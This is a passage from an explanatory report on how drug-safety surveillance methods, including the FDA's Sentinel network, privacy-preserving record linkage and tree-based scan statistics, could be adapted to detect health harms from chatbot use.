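| Insurer with younger members | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 14 | 100,000 | 46 |

Within each insurer, exposed and unexposed people fall ill at the same rate. The totals nevertheless give a relative risk of 14 ÷ 46, or 0.30, as if the product prevented two-thirds of cases. The usual remedy is the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, which compares people only within each insurer and then combines the comparisons:

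RR = Σ(a × U / T) ÷ Σ(b × E / T)

Here a and b are the numbers of exposed and unexposed cases at one insurer, E and U are the exposed and unexposed person-years, and T is E plus U. In the example, both sums are 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4, so the relative risk is 1. The centre can calculate this without seeing any patient's record. If the program also divides the counts by age, sex or month, the centre can correct for those too. Partners can also run more complex adjustments locally and return only the results.

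The centre cannot correct for something the program did not tabulate. If an analyst notices an excess of cases and wonders whether all the patients also took a second drug, the partners must run another program to find out. Finer tables also bring back some of the privacy risk. A row for women aged 40 to 44 in one region with one rare illness may contain a single patient, whom a neighbour could recognise. Networks commonly withhold very small counts for this reason, although the counts that matter most for a rare harm are small.

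Summary tables also don't show the course of an individual case. To investigate an alert further, the FDA can use a separate Sentinel tool to request patient-level histories of medical visits and prescriptions, so the network sometimes shares more than totals.

### Concerns the system could not study

When a safety concern arises, the FDA first decides whether ARIA, the part of Sentinel that runs these standard analyses, could study it. Taherifard and colleagues reviewed the agency's public records and found that it had judged ARIA insufficient for 333 of 579 concerns (57.5%) between 2016 and 2024. Between 2016 and 2021, the agency judged ARIA insufficient for 165 of the 187 concerns that came up before a drug's approval.

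The main reason was that insurance claims lack some clinical information. For example, a claim records that a patient had a blood test, because somebody had to pay for it, but usually not the result. The Sentinel Operations Center lists the causes for 2022 to 2024, excluding concerns mainly about pregnancy. One concern could have several causes.

| Cause | Number of concerns |
|---|---|
| Missing structured clinical data, such as test results | 60 |
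| No adequate codes for the condition | 43 |
| No validated method of identifying it from codes | 25 |
| Necessary details found only in clinical notes | 25 |
| Too little observation time | 25 |
| Need for a link to data that ARIA lacked | 21 |
| Use of over-the-counter medicines not recorded | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

Sample size ranks almost last, and adding another 100 million people with the same kinds of records would have helped with only three of these concerns. Even a good method of identifying an outcome may not be enough. Researchers had validated a method of finding cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, in claims, and about 90% of the cases it found were genuine. The FDA still wanted a more precise definition for patients with multiple sclerosis.

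These figures count the questions that the FDA judged the data unable to answer. They don't measure how often distributed queries fail, because a distributed query would give the same result as a pooled database if the program collected the same counts. The system was useful for some of the remaining questions. Of 87 completed drug studies that Taherifard and colleagues could identify, 27 reassured the FDA that it needed no further action, and 10 contributed to a change in a drug's label.

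The gap in coverage of over-the-counter medicines matters most for AI because these medicines are the nearest parallel to chatbots. The operations centre thinks ARIA's current infrastructure probably can't close this gap.

### Linking health records to claims

The FDA has responded mainly by linking claims to electronic health records, which contain test results, body weight, smoking habits and doctors' notes. Two commercial suppliers provide linked data on over 21 million people, and four academic institutions provide more detailed data, including doctors' notes, on another 4.5 million.

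Health records can reveal an exposure that claims miss. In a project on cannabis products, researchers used diagnosis codes, laboratory results and medication lists in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records to find 45,329 patients with suspected use. Claims alone would have identified 14,587, according to slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Sixteenth Annual Sentinel Initiative Public Workshop* (2024). The researchers were then still searching the doctors' notes. Chatbot use involves no laboratory test or prescription, so a similar search would depend mainly on the notes. It would find only patients whose doctors had asked about chatbots and written down the answer, and these would tend to be patients who were already in trouble.

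Linked data are also much smaller than claims data, and they shrink quickly. The same slides estimate how many cases would remain for a recently approved drug, starting from 20 million people:

| | Type 2 diabetes | Rheumatoid arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,530,000 | 170,000 |
| Those taking the drug | 26,010 | 2,890 |
| Those meeting the study's requirements | 10,404 | 1,156 |
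| Cases of a common side effect in six months | 260 | 29 |
| Cases of a rare side effect in six months | 10 | 1 |

Chatbots would be easier to study in this respect. If half of the 20 million used one, an illness that strikes 10 in 100,000 people each year would produce about 1,000 cases a year among users. A fairly small set of detailed, linked records could therefore be more useful than a huge set of claims, at least for AI products with many users.

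Linked studies have so far been slow. One that compared two classes of diabetes drug took 150 to 180 days from protocol to report, according to the slides, plus the time needed to refresh the data. The study adjusted for smoking, alcohol and body mass index, which claims rarely include, and found no sign of an increased risk of acute pancreatitis (hazard ratio 0.85, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.07).

Sentinel has also linked records across institutions. An insurer may know that a member stopped making claims without knowing whether the member died, or of what. Sentinel therefore matched Medicare and Medicaid records, and those of a group of patients from two national insurers, to the National Death Index. This raised the number of records with a cause of death from 4.2 million to nearly 82.4 million. Sentinel also matches mothers to their babies, mainly through the family's insurance number. These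 links work because both sides hold reliable identifiers and the organisations have agreed on terms.

### Why AI needs a different network

A Sentinel partner can usually use its own records alone to count the people who took a drug and then fell ill. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* explains that claims capture a member's pharmacy purchases, medical visits and hospital stays for as long as the member is enrolled.

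For AI, developers hold the records of exposure, while hospitals, insurers and government agencies hold the records of outcomes. Suppose a region has a million residents, of whom 300,000 use a certain chatbot. In a year, 130 residents are admitted to hospital with some illness. If the chatbot has no effect, about 39 of the 130 should be users. If it doubles the risk from 10 to 20 per 100,000, about 60 should be. The developer knows it has 300,000 users, and the hospitals know they admitted 130 patients, but neither knows how many of the patients were users. Exchanging summary tables cannot help, because neither table contains that number.

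One way around this is to compare regions with different levels of use. This requires only totals for each region, but it makes the effect look smaller because the totals include people who don't use the chatbot. Suppose 40% of people in one region use it and 20% in another, and use doubles a person's risk from 10 to 20 per 100,000. The overall rates would be 14 and 12 per 100,000, and a gap that small could easily come from differences in age, income or access to doctors. Measuring the effect on users requires knowing which patients used the chatbot, and that means linking the two sets of records.

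For the linkage, a developer could supply each account's model version, weeks and hours of use, and perhaps a broad category of purpose. It would not need to supply the text of anyone's conversations. All developers would have to put these data into one format, with the same definition of an active day and the same way of recording an update. This would be AI's equivalent of a common data model, and agreeing on it would probably take longer than writing the software, because each company now counts its users differently.

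### Consented panels

The simplest method is to ask volunteers to share a summary of their chatbot use and let researchers see their medical records. Nobody else's data are shared, and the volunteers know what they are giving up, but researchers then hold unusually revealing files on them.

The difficulty is recruiting enough people. In the earlier example, analysts needed 100,000 users to have an 84% chance of detecting a doubling of a 10-in-100,000 risk. If 5% of those invited agreed, researchers would have to invite two million people. Existing health studies could supply some participants. UK Biobank, for instance, follows about 500,000 volunteers and is already linked to their health records. But its volunteers were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, so none are in their teens or twenties, and the heaviest chatbot users are likely to be younger than they are.

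Volunteers may also differ from other users in ways related to the harm itself. A person who has become secretive about a chatbot, or who believes that companies are watching them, is unlikely to sign up. A panel could therefore miss harms that make people unwilling to participate.

### Hashed identifiers

The second method covers many more people. The developer and the insurer each run an identifier, such as an email address or phone number, through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed-length string. The same phone number always gives the same string, so they can find shared customers by comparing strings, without sending the numbers themselves.

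Plain hashing protects people much less than it appears to. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in well under a minute. Anyone with the list of hashes could then look up the phone numbers. The organisations can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, but anyone who knows the key can still recover the numbers.

Matching is also unreliable. Insurers identify people mainly by name, date of birth, address and insurance number, while a chatbot company may have only an email address that the customer never gave to the insurer. People who use a chatbot without an account have no identifier. A Sentinel partner would also have to do the matching before it converts its data, or keep a separate key, because it masks direct identifiers during the conversion.

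Missed matches distort the result fairly little if they occur at random. If matching finds only 80% of the users in the region with a million residents, the other 60,000 are counted as non-users, and a true relative risk of 2 appears as 1.85. The error is much larger if matching finds 90% of users who stay well but only half of those who fall ill, perhaps because people in crisis move house or lose their phones more often. The records would then show 30 cases among some 270,000 identified users and 100 cases among about 730,000 others. That gives a relative risk of 0.81, so a chatbot that doubles the risk would appear to reduce it. Before trusting any result, analysts would have to check how well the matching works for people who became ill, for example in a small group whose chatbot use they know from another source.

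### A trusted third party

In the third method, an independent organisation does the matching. Health researchers in several countries already divide such work so that no team sees everything. One team receives names and birth dates but no medical details, and issues a random number for each matched person. Another receives the medical details, labelled with those numbers instead of names. For AI, the developer would send its usage summaries and the health systems would send their outcomes, both labelled with the same random numbers, and the analysts would release only tables.

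Once this is in place, the rest can work much as Sentinel does. A third party in each region or country could act as a data partner, holding both exposure and outcome data, running a standard program, and returning counts. An independent body would be a better choice than an insurer, because an insurer that learned which members used a chatbot for emotional support could be tempted to use that information when setting prices.

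Linking the records creates a privacy risk because one organisation holds, or can reconstruct, a file connecting people's chatbot use to their illnesses. Hackers and litigants would want that file. In November 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it over copyright. A linked file would need legal protection from such orders as well as good encryption.

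Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. With a technique called private set intersection, two organisations can compute how many people appear on both of their lists without showing each other the lists. The answers can still leak information, especially if somebody asks the same question before and after one person joins. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting such leaks, deals with this by adding random noise. A common version adds noise to each count with a standard deviation of

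√2 / ε

where ε (epsilon) is the amount of privacy loss that the organisations will accept. With ε = 1, the noise is about 1.4, which hardly matters if the count is 60. But the losses add up. If analysts want counts for 1,000 outcomes and must keep the total at 1, the simplest method of accounting allows 0.001 for each, and the noise rises to about 1,400. Better methods reduce this considerably, since few people have more than a handful of the illnesses. Still, searching every outcome for an unanticipated harm uses up far more privacy than asking about one suspected harm.

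Whatever the method, developers would have to agree to take part or be made to. The FDA similarly had to persuade insurers to share data voluntarily. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* attributes the agency's success to involving the data holders in designing the system, letting them keep control of their records, hiring a private organisation to run it and limiting its use to safety research. The same terms might appeal to AI companies, but a developer would be supplying evidence against its own product, whereas an insurer loses little if Sentinel finds a problem with another company's drug.

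### What developers can see in their own logs

Developers do not need to wait for linkage to study how people use their models. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, which analyses conversations with its Claude models while keeping them from human readers. It works in stages:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and extracts features such as the topic, the language and what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
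2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. Claude writes a title and a description for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, and checks the descriptions for private information that slipped through.
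5. Analysts browse the hierarchy and see how common each group is, without opening the conversations.

In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It doesn't need a list of topics beforehand, which is unusual among monitoring tools and makes it well suited to noticing new behaviour. Anthropic used it, for example, to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

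Clio could supply a useful part of the exposure record by showing what people use a model for, but it cannot establish whether those people later came to harm. When a user goes into hospital, the messages stop, just as they would if the user had switched to a competitor. Clio can detect a later event only if the person returns and mentions it, and people who have died or lost faith in the product will not. Like any provider's logs, Clio's data also lack non-users for comparison.

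Two of Clio's design choices limit it further. It summarises conversations one at a time, so a harm that develops over three months of daily contact may not be visible in any single summary. Its minimum group size protects privacy but also removes patterns that affect only a few people. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a sample of a million conversations may contain too few examples to form a group. Even an excellent log analysis would therefore need outcome data to serve as active surveillance.

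### What the law requires developers to monitor or share

The EU's AI Act comes closest of any existing law to requiring surveillance. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. It is meant to show whether the system still complies with the Act, so a provider could satisfy Article 72 without obtaining anyone's health records. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and certain regulated products, so a general chatbot that people talk to about their lives does not normally qualify.

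Article 73 requires providers of the same systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This is passive surveillance, so it would miss a rise in a common illness that nobody had connected with AI. Both articles depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses.

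The models behind the main chatbots fall under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and has applied since August 2025. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty, too, begins only once somebody has recognised an incident. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

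California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets a much higher threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that caused 500 extra hospital admissions across the country, one at a time, would not meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but does not take effect until January 2027.

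Another Californian law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They will not have to report how many users they have, so the state will not be able to calculate a referral rate from the reports alone. The Federal Trade Commission can demand more information. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It could use the same power to obtain usage figures, but such orders are for occasional inquiries and would not provide a continuing supply of data.

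None of these rules obliges a developer to provide usage records for linkage with health data. The European Health Data Space regulation, however, will require holders of health records to make them available for approved purposes, including public health monitoring, through national bodies that keep the data in secure computing environments. Most of those provisions apply from March 2029. One of these bodies could serve as the trusted third party if the law also gave it access to developers' usage records.

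## Scanning every outcome for harms no one named in advance

Linked records would let analysts check for any harm they already suspect, but to find one that nobody suspects, they have to search every outcome on file. The main tool for this is the tree-based scan statistic. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff first proposed it in 2003 for monitoring deaths from occupational disease, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Analysts usually run it with a free program called TreeScan, which the FDA uses in Sentinel.

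### Arranging outcomes in a tree

Analysts who search for unknown harms don't know how broadly to define each outcome. *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic* (Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a drug that damages the heart. The drug might affect only the mitral valve, all the valves, or the heart in several ways. Analysts who test single diagnosis codes may miss a harm spread over several codes because each has too few cases. A harm confined to one code may go unnoticed among unrelated illnesses if they test only broad groups.

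A tree lets researchers test every level at once. Its leaves are individual codes, related codes join into branches, and the largest branches cover whole body systems. Each leaf or branch is a node. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a tree whose nodes range from paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, to all diseases of the digestive system.

Suppose researchers match each user of a new product with one similar person who uses something else, and count new diagnoses in both groups. These invented figures show part of the tree:

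| Node | Cases among users | Cases among comparators | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Febrile seizure | 10 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Complex febrile seizure | 12 | 5 | 1.48 |
| Other convulsions | 8 | 3 | 1.18 |
| All convulsions | 30 | 12 | 3.98 |
| All nervous system disorders | 130 | 112 | 0.67 |

The excess is clearest for convulsions as a group. It is weaker in each separate code and barely visible when convulsions are pooled with other nervous system disorders.

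The last column gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which measures how poorly the counts fit the assumption of no effect. If the product has no effect and the groups are equal in size, each case is equally likely to be in either group. Let c be the number of cases among users and n the number among comparators. The LLR compares the probability of the observed counts under the split that fits them best with their probability under an even split:

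LLR = c × ln(c / (c + n)) + n × ln(n / (c + n)) + (c + n) × ln 2

This applies when c exceeds n. Otherwise the LLR is zero, because the scan looks only for excess harm. For all convulsions,

30 × ln(30/42) + 12 × ln(12/42) + 42 × ln 2 ≈ 3.98

The observed counts are therefore about 54 times as probable under the best-fitting split as under an even one. This is the Bernoulli form of the statistic for 1:1 comparisons. If the groups differ in size, analysts replace the even split with the share of cases they would expect among users.

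### Correcting for thousands of outcomes

The result for convulsions looks convincing only when taken alone. If a fair coin assigned each of the 42 cases to a group, the chance of 30 or more among users would be about 0.004. But if the tree had 2,000 independent nodes like this one and the product affected none of them, about eight would still show a result this extreme, and the chance of at least one would be 99.96%.

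TreeScan corrects for this by comparing the largest LLR in the real data with the largest that chance produces. For a 1:1 comparison, the procedure, known as Monte Carlo simulation, runs as follows:

1. The program keeps the total number of cases for each code, but assigns each case at random to users or comparators.
2. It calculates the LLR at every node and records only the largest.
3. It repeats this many times, for example 9,999.
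4. It ranks the largest LLR from the real data among the simulated ones. If R is the rank, the p-value is R / (9,999 + 1).

A real maximum that ranked 430th out of 10,000 would have a p-value of 0.043. The program can rank any other node's LLR against the same simulated maxima. Because each simulated maximum is the highest LLR anywhere in its tree, the p-value already accounts for the number of nodes. If the product affects no outcome and nothing else distorts the comparison, the chance of any alert is 5%, however large the tree. The nodes don't have to be independent, because branches share cases with their leaves in the simulated data just as they do in the real data.

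With 2,000 independent nodes, the corrected p-value for 30 cases against 12 is 0.9996. If every node had 42 cases, an alert would require a split of at least 35 against 7.

### What the correction costs

Suppose the product doubles the risk of convulsions. Analysts who had named convulsions beforehand would get an alert if at least 27 of the 42 cases were among users, which has a 69% chance of happening. In the scan of 2,000 outcomes, the chance of an alert is about 1%. Raising it to 69% would take about 184 cases, more than four times as many.

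Most of the increase in cases needed comes from scanning at all, rather than from the number of outcomes scanned. With 83,000 independent outcomes, roughly the number in the FDA's scans, the cases needed would rise only to about 260, so there is little statistical reason to leave out plausible outcomes.

A 1:1 comparison can also miss very rare harms, even when every case is among users. If 11 users and no comparators develop an illness, the LLR is 11 × ln 2, or 7.6. In one real scan, described below, an LLR of 8.0 only just qualified as an alert. At that threshold, a 1:1 comparison needs at least 12 cases to detect a harm.

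Maro, Dashevsky and Kulldorff (2017), in *Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data-Mining*, measured the statistical power of a scan on a realistic tree of diagnosis codes. They started with about 13,000 codes and removed common minor complaints, conditions that a medical product was unlikely to cause, and conditions such as cancer that were unlikely to appear within weeks, which left 7,306 nodes. Using real rates of illness among people aged 9 to 26, they simulated a vaccine that caused 100 extra cases of fainting per million doses, when about 311 cases would have occurred anyway in the eight weeks after vaccination. The scan raised an alert 90% of the time with a million doses and 43% of the time with half a million. For lupus, with one or two cases expected per million doses, 20 extra cases gave a 97% chance of an alert.

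These results assume that analysts know when the harm occurs. In the fainting example, the extra cases came in the first four weeks. Wrongly specifying one week cut the power with a million doses from 90% to 6%, because most of the extra cases were counted in the comparison period. TreeScan can instead try many time windows for each outcome and correct for the additional tests, which gave a power of 59%. This would be a sensible option for AI, since nobody knows whether an unanticipated harm would take days or months to appear, but it detects only cases that cluster in time.

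People may also have more diagnoses because they see doctors more often. In the vaccine data, recorded events were about 40% more common than expected in the four weeks after vaccination, which Maro and colleagues attribute to follow-up visits. In their simulations with a million doses, an increase of only 20% across all outcomes made a false alert virtually certain. A conditional version of the test, which compares each node's split with the split across the whole tree, kept false alerts close to 5%. A scan of chatbot use would probably need this version, because chatbots may change how often people see a doctor. But the conditional test can't detect a product that raises every outcome by the same proportion.

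### What scans have found

Li and colleagues found 44 studies of the method up to May 2025. Of these, 16 applied it to vaccines, 10 to drugs and 5 to other purposes, while 13 developed the method itself. Statistically significant findings appeared in 33 of the 44, but this is not a success rate because the findings include side effects that doctors already knew about, the reviewers did not assess the studies' quality, and they acknowledge that scans with negative results may have gone unpublished.

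In a 2013 study, Kulldorff and colleagues scanned 732 groups of diseases among people taking certain antifungal and diabetes drugs, and 24 were significant. Because many of the groups overlapped, these amounted to 10 separate findings. Five were known side effects, four probably reflected the illnesses for which patients took the drugs, and one was possibly worth investigating.

Fralick, Kulldorff and colleagues (2021), in *A novel data mining application to detect safety signals*, tested the method on canagliflozin, a diabetes drug. They used US insurance claims from its first two and a half years on the market and followed patients for up to 180 days. They compared new users with patients starting two other kinds of diabetes drug, DPP-4 inhibitors and GLP-1 agonists, after matching them on recorded characteristics. Among hospital and emergency diagnoses, the only serious harm to reach significance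 in both comparisons was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood:

| Node | Comparison drug | Cases on canagliflozin | Cases on comparison drug | Rate ratio | LLR | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diabetic ketoacidosis | DPP-4 inhibitors | 66 | 60 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 0.043 |
| Type 2 diabetes with ketoacidosis | DPP-4 inhibitors | 41 | 32 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 0.230 |
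| All diabetic ketoacidosis | GLP-1 agonists | 92 | 53 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 0.0006 |
| Type 2 diabetes with ketoacidosis | GLP-1 agonists | 56 | 30 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.032 |

The first two rows show why the tree helps. The narrower code had a higher rate ratio but too few cases, and combining related codes produced the alert. (The DPP-4 group was more than twice as large, so 66 cases against 60 is a real difference in rates.)

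When the researchers added outpatient diagnoses, the scan also detected genital yeast infections, another known side effect. One comparison produced an alert for routine gynaecological examinations, apparently because women with infections had seen a doctor. The scan did not detect bone fractures or amputations, which had both appeared as possible harms in a clinical trial. Fralick and colleagues suggest that these may affect mainly older and sicker patients, and their database contained relatively few such patients.

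The FDA ran three pilot scans in 2022, each covering about 83,000 outcomes and excluding cancer and pregnancy. *Signal Identification Studies in Sentinel* (Maro, 2024) describes their designs, and the Sentinel Operations Center summarises the alerts.

| Drug | Comparison | Size | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide, for diabetes | People taking sitagliptin, another diabetes drug | 134,007 matched pairs | Nausea and vomiting, diarrhoea, constipation, stomach and bowel pain, obesity, abnormal weight loss, metabolic problems, sleep apnoea |
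| Erenumab, for preventing migraine | The same patients at other times | 63,412 or 77,152 patients, depending on the analysis | Constipation, headache, abnormal scans of the nervous system, "other specified cerebrovascular disease", sepsis, pneumonia, cough, COVID-19 |
| Filgrastim-sndz, a near-copy of a drug that raises white blood cell counts | People taking the original | 43,009 matched pairs | Arthritis in several joints, leg pain, disorders of the peripheral nerves |

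Many of these alerts have an obvious explanation. Semaglutide often causes nausea, and people who take it are more likely to have obesity and sleep apnoea already. The COVID-19 alert for erenumab probably reflected an outbreak. The FDA took no regulatory action on any of the three drugs.

It now scans routinely. A scan of risankizumab, a drug for psoriasis and Crohn's disease, found a cluster of gallstone diagnoses 9 to 11 days after the first dose, but only when analysts let the time window vary. Another scan compared two influenza drugs and found that acute bronchitis was 9% more common with baloxavir than with oseltamivir (p = 0.01), which shows that a very small difference can cross the threshold when the groups are large. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the results have generally matched those of earlier clinical trials. Two scans prompted formal investigations, and the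 FDA closed both at an early stage.

This record shows that the method can recover known harms, but finding unknown ones is harder. When researchers already know that a drug causes ketoacidosis, they can tell whether their comparison and follow-up period suit that harm and which alerts to believe. A stricter test would fix the whole design beforehand and run it on data from before anyone knew of the harm. Fralick and colleagues came close by using early data, but the side effects were well established by the time they published.

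The FDA's scans had not led to a confirmed new harm by the end of 2024. The scanned drugs may have had no unknown harms large enough to detect, or the scans may have missed them. To help tell which, analysts can plant artificial harms of different sizes in the data, as Maro and colleagues did, and check how often the scan finds them. When a scan finds nothing, they can then at least rule out harms above a certain size.

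### An outcome tree for AI

The same statistic would work for AI if researchers had a tree and could count events among users of a model and among suitable comparators. The table shows one path, from broad to narrow, through each of three possible kinds of tree.

| Level | Diagnosis codes | Other official records | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad group | Mental and behavioural disorders | Financial difficulty | Trouble in close relationships |
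| Narrower group | Anxiety disorders | Problem debt | Conflict with a partner |
| Leaf | Panic disorder | Personal bankruptcy | User reports moving out after an argument about the chatbot |

Diagnosis codes are the easiest place to start because the tree already exists, but researchers would need to prune it differently. They can reasonably leave cancer out of a four-week vaccine study, but nobody knows enough about how chatbots affect health to exclude many branches, and the extra outcomes reduce statistical power only slightly.

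The existing tree also groups illnesses largely by body system, and the effects of an AI harm may not all fall within one group. A chatbot that keeps people awake, for example, might cause insomnia, road injuries and worsening migraine, which belong to different branches. If each had a modest excess, like the individual seizure codes in the first table, no narrow branch would combine them. *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) allows an outcome to belong to several groups, so road injuries could count under both injuries and possible effects of sleep loss. Somebody has to think of the second group beforehand, but they only need to suspect that lost sleep matters, without predicting which illness it will cause.

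Records of debt, employment, schooling or crime have no single classification comparable to the one for diagnoses. Researchers would have to build one and decide, for example, whether a missed rent payment and a bankruptcy belong together. They could scan all these records as one tree only if they had linked the records to the same people. Otherwise they would have to run separate scans and divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among them.

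Free text could add outcomes that have no code. According to *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*, doctors' notes may capture subtle harms that never lead to a formal diagnosis, but they make it hard to establish that a problem began after a particular exposure. In *Electronic Health Record (EHR) Enhanced Signal Detection Using Tree-Based Scan Statistic Methods*, Russo, Kattinakere Sreedhara and colleagues tested the idea on sulfonylureas, a class of diabetes drugs that they expected to cause more low blood sugar than DPP-4 inhibitors. Diagnosis codes from hospitals and emergency departments produced no alert. Adding outcomes that software had extracted from clinical notes produced an alert for headaches, a possible symptom of low blood sugar (p = 0.047). Adding laboratory results produced the same alert. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the p-value only just crossed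 the threshold and headaches have so many causes that analysts who did not already expect low blood sugar might have dismissed the alert.

Chatbot conversations are a much larger source of text. A language model could record events that users mention in them, such as losing a job, stopping a medicine or falling out with a friend, and arrange these events in a hierarchy, as Anthropic's Clio does with topics. There are no conversations from non-users, but a developer could compare people on two versions of a model. If it rolled out an update to a random half of its users, each event would be equally likely in either half unless the update had an effect, which is the assumption behind the 1:1 formula.

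An update might also change how much people disclose without changing what happens to them. If the new version asks more personal questions, users will mention more divorces even if no more of them divorce. To limit other errors, developers should use the same labelling model throughout and hide from it which version each user had. Even then, they would need to check important alerts against outside records.

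Analysts can also scan a tree of exposures instead of outcomes. *High‐Throughput Screening Using the Self‐Controlled Tree‐Based Scan Statistic* started with people admitted to hospital with severe acute liver injury and scanned the drugs they had recently begun taking. The review by Li and colleagues includes a study in which the drug company GSK scanned the manufacturing histories of its vaccine batches for problems that affected related batches. An AI version could start with a single outcome and arrange exposures by developer, model family, version and product. The same analysis would test for a harm common to all chatbots and for one introduced by a single update, so researchers would not have to choose a level of the tree beforehand.

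### Why a scan can find only recorded harms

A scan can find a link between a product and an outcome that nobody suspected, but only if the outcome was recorded. Heart attacks had a diagnosis code long before anyone connected them with rofecoxib, so a scan could in principle have raised an alert. Fralick and colleagues point out that their scan might have missed light-headedness, which had no specific code.

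A new kind of harm might still appear under an existing diagnosis code. If doctors saw an unfamiliar mental disturbance in chatbot users, they would probably enter the nearest diagnosis or an "unspecified" one. The scan could then show that something was wrong, but investigators would have to read the case histories to learn what it was. This works only if enough doctors choose the same code or closely related ones.

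Scans can also miss harms that do have a suitable code. To avoid counting long-standing illnesses as side effects, analysts usually include only new diagnoses. Maro and colleagues ignored an event if the person had received a related diagnosis in the previous 183 days. Under that rule, a hospital admission for depression in June would not count if the person had been diagnosed with depression in March. Many of the people most vulnerable to a harmful chatbot would already have a diagnosis, so scans for AI harms should probably add separate outcomes for worsening illness, such as a first hospital admission or a change of medication.

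### Categories created after seeing the data

TreeScan requires analysts to specify the tree before they run the test, as the Sentinel System's *TreeScan Basics* explains. Categories that a language model builds from conversations may break this rule, depending on what information the model is given.

Suppose the hierarchy is built from all the conversations together, without information about which version of the chatbot each person used, and analysts then keep it fixed. The test is still valid, even though the categories come from the same data, because the simulation reassigns people between versions while leaving the categories unchanged. Similarly, one of the studies in the review by Li and colleagues used cluster analysis to inform the classification of birth defects for drug surveillance.

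This fails if the text reveals the version. For example, the new version may use a distinctive phrase that users repeat. The language model could then create a category that mostly contains people on that version, and the scan would raise an alert about a difference in wording. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the language model only short, neutral descriptions of the events that users report.

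The test is invalid if analysts choose categories after seeing which group had more cases. Suppose 20 unrelated outcomes have 10 cases each, and the product affects none of them. By chance, users will have more cases than comparators in seven or eight of the outcomes. If analysts combine those into a new category, it will contain about 50 cases among users and 25 among comparators. The product will appear to double the risk, with a p-value of about 0.003. A standard simulation does not correct for this because it treats the new category as if it had existed from the start. Researchers could instead rebuild the categories within every simulated dataset, but if a language model builds them, that might take thousands of full runs.

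A simpler remedy is to discover categories in one sample and test them in another. Researchers would randomly split users into two halves, keeping each person's conversations together. In the first half, they could freely compare the versions, regroup events and read examples. They would then write down definitions of the categories that looked worrying, freeze the labelling model and its instructions, and apply them to the second half. If they tested 20 categories there, each would need a p-value below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025.

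Splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each half. Take a harm that doubles the risk and produces 184 cases, enough for a 69% chance of an alert in a scan of 2,000 fixed categories. With 92 cases in each half, it has about an 80% chance of reaching a p-value below 0.01 in the first half. About 16 harmless categories would also reach that threshold by chance. In the second half, after correction for the shorter list, the real harm has about a 66% chance of an alert, so its chance of passing both stages is about 53%. This loss is worth accepting for harms that would otherwise have no category, but diagnosis codes already have a tree, so using all the data at once is better for them.

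Splitting the data protects against patterns that arise by chance, but it does not remove confounding. If distressed people tend to choose one chatbot over another, the same misleading excess will appear in both halves.

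## Testing repeatedly as data arrive

Analysts who scan records only at the end of each year may find a harm months after there was enough data to detect it. Testing every week is faster, but each extra test is another chance for a false alarm.

In the example of 100,000 users and an illness that strikes 10 of them a year, suppose the AI model has no effect. If analysts test the running total every week and raise an alert the first time p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm during the year is about 17%, compared with just under 5% for a single test at the end. More than half of these false alarms come in the first ten weeks, when two to five cases are enough to raise an alert. If the testing never stopped, a false alarm would eventually be almost certain.

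### How MaxSPRT works

Sequential tests prevent this by requiring stronger evidence for an alert. Abraham Wald developed the first one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares the hypothesis of no added risk with one relative risk that analysts choose beforehand, and the result can depend on that choice. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that early vaccine monitoring in the US ran into this problem. Suppose a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, and analysts observe 120 cases when they expected 100. The data fit a relative risk of 1.2 better than no added risk, but they fit no added risk better than a relative risk of 2, so analysts who had chosen 2 would wrongly conclude that the vaccine was safe.

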